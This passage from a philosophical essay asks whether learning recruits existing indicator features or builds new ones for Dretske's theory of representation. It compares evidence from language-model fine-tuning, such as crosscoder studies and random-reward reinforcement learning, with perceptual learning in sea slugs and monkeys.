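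How much fine-tuning appears to change a language model depends on what is measured. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B, separately on four tasks. The model's activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees or less. Chopra also converted the activations into feature values with a sparse autoencoder built for the original model, and the similarity between those values fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer. This drop is weak evidence for new features, because a small turn in the activations can switch many existing features on or off, and the original model's features may describe the fine-tuned model less well.

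In theory, fine-tuning can build new features. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in one kind of network, it can add a unit for a property that pretraining never covered while leaving the old features intact. The number of examples this takes grows in proportion to the number of inputs to the network, whereas the number needed to learn the whole task from scratch grows with the number of features the task involves. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats reuse and new learning as matters of degree, varying both the starting weights and how much the new task's features overlap with the old one's.

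### Whether chat models have new features

To find features that fine-tuning created, researchers can train a crosscoder on a base model and the chat model made from it. If a feature's direction has zero length in the base model, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found 3,176 such features in a small Gemma model and showed that most were artefacts.

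The crosscoder can wrongly label a feature as new, partly because its penalty on the length of directions can push a weak direction to zero even when the base model has the feature. It may also describe the same concept with one feature in the chat model and a combination of others in the base model. Minder's group therefore calculated how much of each supposedly new feature would best fit the base model's activations. That amount should be close to zero if the base model lacks the feature, but for most of the 3,176 features it wasn't.

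They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text instead of penalising length. Far more of its chat-only features passed the test. Some respond when a user says something false, and others when a user asks for harmful instructions or about the model's own experiences. The researchers added the half of these features that were most specific to the chat model to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. Near the start of an answer, this closed about 50% of the gap to the chat model's normal predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

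These features are therefore real differences between the models, but they may not be new. Minder and colleagues say their method can't distinguish a feature learned in chat training from an old feature that has started to respond to different text. This is especially hard because 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. An old feature for harmful requests might look new if it started to respond at those markers.

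Later methods make the differences easier to find but do not settle this dispute. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding features that affected behaviour in all ten of its fine-tuned test models, and none when it compared two identical copies of a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder that reserves part of its feature list for each model, so researchers still need to check that the features in one model's part are absent from the other model.

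For Dretske's condition, whether the information is new matters more than whether the crosscoder's feature is new. If a probe can detect from the base model's activations that a user has said something false, fine-tuning had an indicator to recruit, even if it also moved the information into a new direction. If no probe can detect this, fine-tuning must have built the indicator or at least made the information much easier to read.

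### Improvement from random rewards

A feature can carry information before fine-tuning and affect the output afterwards even if that information does not explain the change. Some evidence for this comes from reinforcement learning with meaningless rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, training the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers.

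A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so on average it doesn't lead gradient descent to strengthen features that produce correct answers. Yet correct answers became more common. One explanation is that clipping, a limit on how far each update can change an answer's probability, may amplify the model's existing tendencies. Another is that the model had already been trained on the problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with random rewards activates stored answers. A third explanation is that strong models can improve in this way whether or not they come from the Qwen family.

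The starting model matters, since Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo 2 model random rewards for responding to strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with instructions to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests that a prompt can bring out a useful behaviour the model already has, and that some random updates then happen to strengthen it.

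Random and genuine rewards probably change a model differently. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards with clipping mostly change how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), rewards for correct answers to logic puzzles made a Qwen model write less code in its reasoning, while random rewards did not significantly change how much code it wrote.

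Training with random rewards is the strongest case against inferring recruitment from reuse. If random rewards strengthened an old feature's effect on the output, the feature would have carried information first and gained control later, like C in the rat. But the rewards would not have depended on anything the feature indicated, so the later training would not have recruited it for what it indicated.

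Ease of use is another rival explanation, even when the targets are genuine. *What shapes feature representations?* found that networks sometimes favour an easier feature over one that predicts the label better. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes an earlier finding by Lovering and colleagues that how easily a feature can be extracted from the pretrained model and how much evidence the fine-tuning examples give for it predict its influence after fine-tuning.

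*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on sentences whose labels fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial rule about the wording. Because both rules predicted the labels equally well, the model's preference for one of them must have come from pretraining. Models favoured the grammatical rule only after pretraining on a great deal of data.

### A control that tests the explanation

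Researchers could fine-tune matched copies of one model to test whether the information a feature carries explains its control over the model's output. Suppose the model has a feature for the past tense. One copy learns to answer "A" to 500 past-tense sentences and "B" to 500 present-tense ones. A control copy sees the same sentences in the same order, but the answer is A for half the sentences in each tense and B for the other half. At several checkpoints, the researchers increase the feature's activation by a fixed amount in both copies and measure how far this shifts the answer towards A.

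If the shift grows equally in both copies, the feature didn't gain control because tense predicted the answer. If it grows only in the first copy and not in the control, that predictive relationship made a difference. In the idealised model with frozen features, if both copies start by giving A and B equal probability, the first is 50 percentage points from its target for each tense, in opposite directions, so training links tense to the answer. In the control, the average gap is zero for both tenses, so no such link forms.

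The control must change exactly half the answers. If it gave B to every past-tense sentence, tense would predict the answers just as well, with the letters swapped. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses this kind of control when it trains one model on another's choices. The control keeps the same collection of chosen words and matches the difficulty of the choices, but half of the choices differ from the original model's.

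Reinforcement learning is harder to match between two copies of a model because each copy produces its own answers. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) trains two copies on a game in which they choose A or B twice and then may get a reward. Both copies receive the same rewards in the same order, but only one copy's rewards depend on its own choices. Their choices can still diverge, so another experiment fixes all the answers in advance and gives both copies the same number of rewards in each update. These experiments test whether control over rewards speeds up later learning. They would also test recruitment if they included interventions on a particular feature.

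The past-tense control changes what tense predicts, but the feature indicates tense in both copies. Dretske's condition is about what C indicates, so researchers should also train a copy on the original answers with the feature's values shuffled among the sentences. The feature would stay as large and as variable as before but would no longer indicate tense. If its link to A did not grow, its size alone could not explain why the link grew in the first copy. To test the contrastive reading, researchers could train another copy on answers that depend on something equally easy to read, such as whether the sentence names a person. The feature for names should then gain control instead of the one for tense.

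This experiment has practical problems. The control copy might memorise its arbitrary answers and use the tense feature to help tell sentences apart, so the researchers should test it early in training and on new sentences. Shuffling a feature's values may also disturb the rest of the network. Reassigning the answers breaks their connection with verb endings as well as with tense, so the control can't by itself show which of the two the feature represents.

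The groups led by Ward, Venhoff and Prakash compared finished models and did not train controls like these. The OpenAI study of persona features comes closer, because its models trained on good advice and those trained on bad advice answered the same questions. The rise in the toxic persona feature separated the two groups perfectly. The feature also rose noticeably when only 5% of the training answers were bad, before any harmful answers appeared in the tests. So the content of the answers clearly mattered. But this comparison explains only why the feature became more active. It doesn't explain why the feature affects the output, which it already did before fine-tuning. Last-layer retraining, in which bird features gained control once backgrounds stopped predicting the label, comes closer to testing the link between a feature and the output.

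### Features that earlier joint shaping built

The features that fine-tuning reuses came from pretraining, which shaped them together with their readouts. Later learning can still recruit these features for a new output, as with the bird features.

The past-tense feature already affected the model's choice of words throughout pretraining. Whether fine-tuning can still recruit it depends on how broadly we define M. Dretske's M is a particular movement, so learning could recruit the rat's lamp detector for lever-pressing even if the detector already made the rat turn its head towards the light. If M were any output at all, fine-tuning could hardly ever recruit a feature for the first time.

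This answer has an awkward consequence for the priority reading. Suppose a model has used a plural-subject feature billions of times to choose "are" over "is", but the feature affected the output before it indicated anything. On the priority reading, the feature does not represent plural subjects. Brief fine-tuning on an arbitrary task, in which the model answers "A" to plural subjects and "B" to singular ones, could then make the feature represent them, even if it responded to every sentence exactly as before. The rat's C also acquires its function without responding differently, but nothing had used C before the lesson. The plural feature was already helping the model choose the right verb, and it is hard to see why a thousand arbitrary answers should give it a function that this long use did not.

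## Whether animals learn by reusing signals or building new ones

In Dretske's example, a rat already has a lamp detector before training, and learning only connects the detector to paw movements. Whether real animals learn this way is a question for neuroscience. If animals also reshape their detectors while learning to use them, a reading of Dretske's condition that excludes trained networks will exclude many animals too.

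### Conditioning in a sea slug

The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than 20 sensory neurons detect these touches, each in its own region of the siphon, and connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. After a shock to the tail, the slug pulls its gill in much harder.

In the experiments that Lockery and Stich describe, researchers paired tail shocks with the activity of one sensory neuron but not another. Afterwards, only the paired neuron produced a stronger gill response. The researchers traced the change to the synapse between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron. In the model that Lockery and Stich present, the shock excites a further neuron that can strengthen any sensory neuron's connections. This further neuron strengthens only the connections of the sensory neuron whose activity was paired with the shock.

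This is classical conditioning, because the shock depends on the touch and not on anything the slug does. The rat's learning is operant conditioning, because its food depends on its pressing the lever. Lockery and Stich think Dretske's account fits both, because in each case learning selects the C that indicates the right F.

The paired neuron fits the contrastive reading well. Training selected it over more than 20 others because the touches it detects came with shocks. It fails a strict priority reading because it already had a weak link to the gill.

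However, the change at the synapse depends only on the neuron's firing and the signal from the shock, whatever caused the neuron to fire. If an experimenter makes the neuron fire with an electrode and then shocks the tail, the connection should strengthen in the same way, even though the firing indicated nothing about touch during training. So we can't tell from the mechanism alone whether learning recruited the neuron for what it indicates. We also need to know what made it fire. The same is true of gradient descent, which uses a feature's activations regardless of what produced them.

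Later research on *Aplysia* supports the central role of these synapses, but it also shows that the motor neuron's side of the synapse changes and that long-lasting learning can involve the growth of new synapses. Neither finding should be a problem for Dretske if, as Lockery and Stich argue, it doesn't matter whether a link is new or strengthened. More importantly, strong shocks can make the sensory neurons themselves easier to excite, so that a lighter touch sets them off. That changes what C responds to as well as what C does. The change is small compared with turning a random unit into a cat detector, but it occurs in about the simplest case of learning that anyone could offer to support Dretske.

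### Hardcastle's objection

The philosopher Valerie Hardcastle doubts that Dretske's account fits even operant conditioning, the kind of learning he built it on. She points out that his theory depends on a notion of function that he never defines, and argues that the notion implicit in it does not match the data from operant conditioning.

She repairs the notion by basing it on the changes that learning is known to make in the brain. She concludes that to explain an animal's behaviour, we need to know only which conditions in the world accompany the activation of a neural circuit and which movement the circuit then triggers. On her account, the animal's goals sometimes help to pick out those conditions.

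A network's feature could easily have counterparts to both of Hardcastle's facts. A high value of the feature goes with the lamp being on and pushes the output towards 1. Those facts don't include whether the circuit tracked the condition before it had any control, so it wouldn't matter if training shaped the tracking and the control together. But Dretske wanted to conclude that C causes M because C indicates F, and listing what C goes with and what it triggers doesn't explain why C causes M. Goals are also harder to find in a network, unless the error measure counts as one.

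### Learning by changing the readout

Perceptual learning, the improvement in seeing or hearing that comes with practice, is the best place to look for changing detectors. Lu and Dosher (2022), in *Current directions in visual perceptual learning*, report that training can raise people's accuracy in judging orientation or the direction of motion from slightly above chance to 90% or more, and can increase their sensitivity to contrast by more than 150%.

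Suppose the task is to say whether a line tilts 2 degrees to the left or to the right of vertical. A neuron that responds most strongly to vertical lines is useless, because it fires equally for both tilts. A neuron that prefers lines tilted 20 degrees to the right is more useful. If it has a typical bell-shaped response, with a peak of 50 spikes a second and a standard deviation of 20 degrees, it fires at about 33 spikes a second for the right tilt and 27 for the left.

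An animal could improve by relying more on the second neuron and less on the first, which researchers call reweighting. Or it could sharpen the second neuron's response, which they call retuning. If the width of that response shrinks from 20 degrees to 15, the neuron fires at about 24 spikes a second for one tilt and 17 for the other, so the difference between the two rates grows from about 6 to about 7.

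*Visual Perceptual Learning and Models* (Dosher and Lu, 2017) describes a detailed model of reweighting. Its sensory units are modelled on neurons in early visual cortex, and physiological measurements fix in advance the orientations and coarseness of pattern each unit responds to. A decision unit adds up their weighted activity. Practice changes only the weights, through Hebbian learning, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. When the learner gets feedback, an extra signal pushes the decision unit towards the correct answer. The model can also learn without feedback, as people sometimes do.

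This is the brain's equivalent of training a readout on frozen features. If this account is right, the neuron that prefers 20 degrees satisfies the contrastive reading. It gains control, rather than the neuron that prefers vertical, because its firing distinguishes the two tilts.

However, the fit of such models is weaker evidence than it looks. Lu and Dosher, who helped develop the reweighting theory, note that virtually all the computational models are of this kind and that the rival theory remains purely verbal, so there are few rival models to compare them with. And a model with fixed sensory units can show only that animals could learn without changing theirs.

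The behavioural evidence is also less decisive than researchers once thought. People who practise a task in one part of the visual field often improve much less in another part. The learning therefore seemed to happen in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where each neuron covers only a small part of the field. But Lu and Dosher point out that the two parts of the field have different neurons, with separate connections to the decision. Changing either the neurons or the connections would confine the improvement to the trained part.

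Another pattern does favour reweighting. Practice at one judgment can fail to help with a different judgment about nearly the same stimuli. If practice sharpened the sensory neurons, it should help with both judgments, because both rely on the same neurons.

### Monkeys watching moving dots

Brain recordings can test more directly where learning happens. Law and Gold (2008), in *Neural correlates of perceptual learning in a sensory-motor but not a sensory cortical area*, trained two monkeys to judge which way a field of dots was moving and to answer with an eye movement. As the monkeys learned, Law and Gold recorded from two areas. The middle temporal area (MT) contains neurons that respond to the direction of motion. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is active as a monkey turns what it sees into a choice of where to look.

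As the monkeys became more sensitive to weak motion, responses in LIP changed but those in MT did not. This fits Dretske's example well, because the MT neurons already indicated the direction of the dots and training apparently changed how the rest of the brain used their signals.

The LIP neurons are a harder case. Neurons of this kind fire before eye movements to particular places, with or without dots. If they help to cause those movements, they had some control over the monkey's gaze before training made them follow the dots' motion. That is the same order as in the three-weight network that started with a readout and no information about the lamp.

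Lu and Dosher acknowledge that reweighting the connections from one area to the next can look like a change of representation in the second area. So the same training can recruit an existing indicator in MT and build a new one in LIP. Whether animal learning meets the priority reading depends on which neurons we choose as C. Dretske chose a state of the rat's visual system, where the answer is most favourable to him.

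The LIP neurons could be part of the link from C to M, rather than C itself, if they merely pass the decision on. But researchers have proposed that their firing represents the accumulated evidence for one direction over the other, which would make them indicators too. Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021), in *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, argue that such a claim needs more than correlation. They also require that the activity affect behaviour, that the behaviour fail without it, and that there be some standard by which the activity can misrepresent. Law and Gold's recordings show the correlation and how it changed, but testing the other requirements takes different experiments.

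LIP isn't a blank slate when training begins, either, so a laboratory monkey is often more like a pretrained network than an untrained one. *Low-dimensional encoding of decisions in parietal cortex reflects long-term training history* compares monkeys that performed the same tasks after different earlier training. The way LIP encoded their decisions depended on that earlier training.

Recordings from MT also don't rule out sensory change elsewhere. In *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning*, Larcombe, Kennard and Bridge (2017) trained people for five days on a motion task shown on one side of the visual field. Activity in MST, an area next to MT, increased more in those who learned more. Such brain scans are too coarse to show whether individual neurons had changed their tuning, and greater activity might reflect closer attention.

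### Evidence that detectors change

Some recordings do show changed tuning. *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity*, a 2025 review, describes a study of V4, an area midway through the visual system, in monkeys trained to discriminate orientations. Neurons covering the trained location responded more strongly and had narrower tuning than those covering the untrained side. In another study, which used electrodes left in place throughout training, V4 neurons became better at distinguishing small differences in contrast. *Occipital and parietal non-invasive brain stimulation enhances perceptual learning and transfer* (2026) cites recordings from awake macaques in which training also sharpened the orientation tuning of neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

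These findings are hard to dismiss, but not all studies agree. *Decision-making processes in perceptual learning depend on effectors* (2024) calls the results on selectivity in early visual cortex somewhat inconsistent. Lu and Dosher add that in animals passively viewing the stimuli or doing another task, changes in early areas accounted for only a small fraction of the improvement. Larger changes appeared in higher areas while the animals performed the trained task, which suggests that these changes depended on what the animals were doing.

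Even slight retuning would matter for Dretske's condition, because the readout would have to change too. In the tilted-line example, the animal might originally have chosen "right" when the neuron fired above 30 spikes a second and "left" otherwise. After retuning, the neuron fires at 24 for the right tilt and 17 for the left, so the old rule gives "left" for both. The sharper detector makes the animal worse at the task until the readout changes. Dosher and Lu make the general point that altered sensory signals would need further reweighting. If retuning happens gradually over days of practice, the detector and its readout have to change together, as they do in a neural network.

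Lu and Dosher say that in simple tasks, the relevant features exist before training, and learning selects or enhances them. For faces, objects and scenes, they think learning might create new high-level representations by combining existing features. If a new representation of a face formed while the animal was already using it, the priority reading would cover the lines and edges it combines but not the representation itself.

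### A hidden contour

The most recent evidence suggests that the choice between changing the detector and changing the readout is too simple. In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two monkeys to find a contour, a row of aligned bars, hidden among randomly oriented bars. Two patterns appeared on either side of the screen for half a second, and the monkey looked towards the one with the contour. The researchers recorded from V4 with a 48-electrode array in each monkey during 15 days of training and 6 further days with the contour turned by 90 degrees.

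Both monkeys improved steadily, then dropped back to near their starting accuracy when the contour turned. The researchers split the V4 response into the first 95 milliseconds after the pattern appeared, when signals coming up from the eye dominate, and the rest of the half second. The early response carried a little information about whether there was a contour, and training did not change that amount. The information in the later response grew as the monkeys learned and fell sharply when the contour turned.

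The later response improved in neurons regardless of their orientation preference. In one monkey, the researchers could compare neurons that preferred roughly the contour's orientation with neurons that preferred roughly the opposite one. The ability to distinguish contour from noise rose by about 60% in the first group and about 55% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other monkey, neurons with little or no orientation preference also improved.

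Guo's group propose that learning mainly changes higher areas. When the trained contour appears, these areas send a stronger signal back to V4, where it spreads to neurons of all kinds. A contour at another angle doesn't activate the trained higher-level cells, so V4 doesn't receive the stronger signal. On this account, readout and representation may be "functionally intertwined".

Guo and colleagues admit that timing alone can't prove that the later signals come from higher areas. Some could be slow signals from the eye or come from circuits within V4. They think the spread of the improvement across neurons is evidence against this, since local learning should mostly have helped the neurons tuned to the contour. They also cite an experiment in which inactivating V4 nearly abolished the late contour responses in V1, which supports the general idea that late signals can come from higher areas.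 For simple features such as the orientation of a grating, they allow that learning may retune neurons instead, and they note that some of these changes persist under anaesthesia, when attention and task demands can't explain them.

If Guo's group are right, a V4 neuron gives an old signal and a new one within the same half second. Its first response is a stable indicator of the kind Dretske's account needs. Its later response became a better indicator because other areas had learned to use contours. The contrastive reading has trouble with this later response because neurons with quite different original preferences gained almost equally, so a neuron's original preference doesn't explain its gain. The recordings also don't show whether the later response helps the monkey choose. It might only reflect a decision that other areas have already made, in which case it has no control over M to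 explain.

### Selecting circuits and growing them

Neuroscientists have long debated a similar question on a larger scale. In the 1970s Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a theory in which the young brain grows more connections than it needs, and experience then stabilises some while the rest disappear. On this view, learning selects among circuits the brain has already produced. In 1997 Steven Quartz and Terrence Sejnowski emphasised growth instead. Their theory, neural constructivism, holds that activity also guides the growth of new branches and connections, so learning extends what the cortex can represent instead of only pruning connections.

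Changeux's theory fits the word "recruited" better, but it doesn't guarantee the priority reading, because a surplus connection may already affect behaviour slightly before experience stabilises it. The theory also leaves open what the surplus circuits indicate. If they are nearly random, they are like the random network that Ramanujan's group turned into a working classifier by switching connections off. That process created a detector from parts that already existed.

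Constructivism is the harder theory to reconcile with the priority reading because, on this theory, joint shaping is normal in the developing brain. It can still fit the contrastive reading, since growth and selection can alternate, as in Garson and Papineau's zebrafish example. Anyone who counts successive versions of one feature as rivals can say the same of a network.

Taken strictly, the priority reading covers very little animal learning, since it excludes even the sea slug's paired neuron. Applied one step at a time, it covers the slug and most of what reweighting explains. It probably also covers much of the learning that retunes a neuron, provided each increase in the neuron's control follows an improvement in its signal. The contrastive reading covers the slug and reweighting without being applied step by step, but it fits poorly where an improvement spreads to neurons regardless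 of what they indicated. The counterfactual reading probably covers the most, since a visual neuron that carried no information about the task would be unlikely to keep control of the animal's choices for long. Testing this would require scrambling the neuron's signals during training and seeing whether it lost its influence.

### Where the comparison with gradient descent fails

None of this makes a brain's learning the same as a network's. In joint shaping, a feature's readout affects how the feature changes. In the *Aplysia* model, a strong link to the gill doesn't make a touch neuron a better touch detector. The slug has only the other half of joint shaping, in which C's activity during the lesson changes its link to M.

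In the monkeys that Guo's group trained, higher areas may well affect V4, but in a different way from backpropagation. The proposed feedback changes how V4 neurons respond while the monkey is looking at the pattern. In an ordinary network, the backward pass adjusts the weights without changing the current activations. The feature improves only from the next step onwards and stays improved after the later layers stop sending back gradients, whereas the V4 neuron loses its boost as soon as the feedback stops.

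The animal also gets much less guidance than gradient descent, which computes a separate slope for every weight. *Reinforcement Learning of Linking and Tracing Contours in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) notes that a monkey learning to find contours gets only a reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. This training still strengthens the response to contours in V1, but how the brain finds the right connections to change is not well understood. Feedback alignment showed that a network can learn with less exact guidance, which makes it a possible model of the brain but not evidence of how the brain works.

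Changing early detectors is also riskier for animals. A monkey uses V1 for everything it sees, and Lu and Dosher argue that retuning it for one task would disturb many others. This is a reason for learning in adult brains to change how later areas use early signals rather than the signals themselves. A network trained on a single task from random weights has no earlier skills to lose. Fine-tuning is the closer comparison, because changes that help with the new examples can make the old features worse at their earlier tasks.

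Researchers therefore still don't know how much joint shaping happens in the brain. Recordings of firing can show that a detector or a decision area improved, but they don't measure the strength of the connections between them. Lu and Dosher say that tracing those connections will require new physiological evidence. Until researchers can track a detector and its connections during the same training, they will know less about the order of events in a monkey's brain than in a small transformer.
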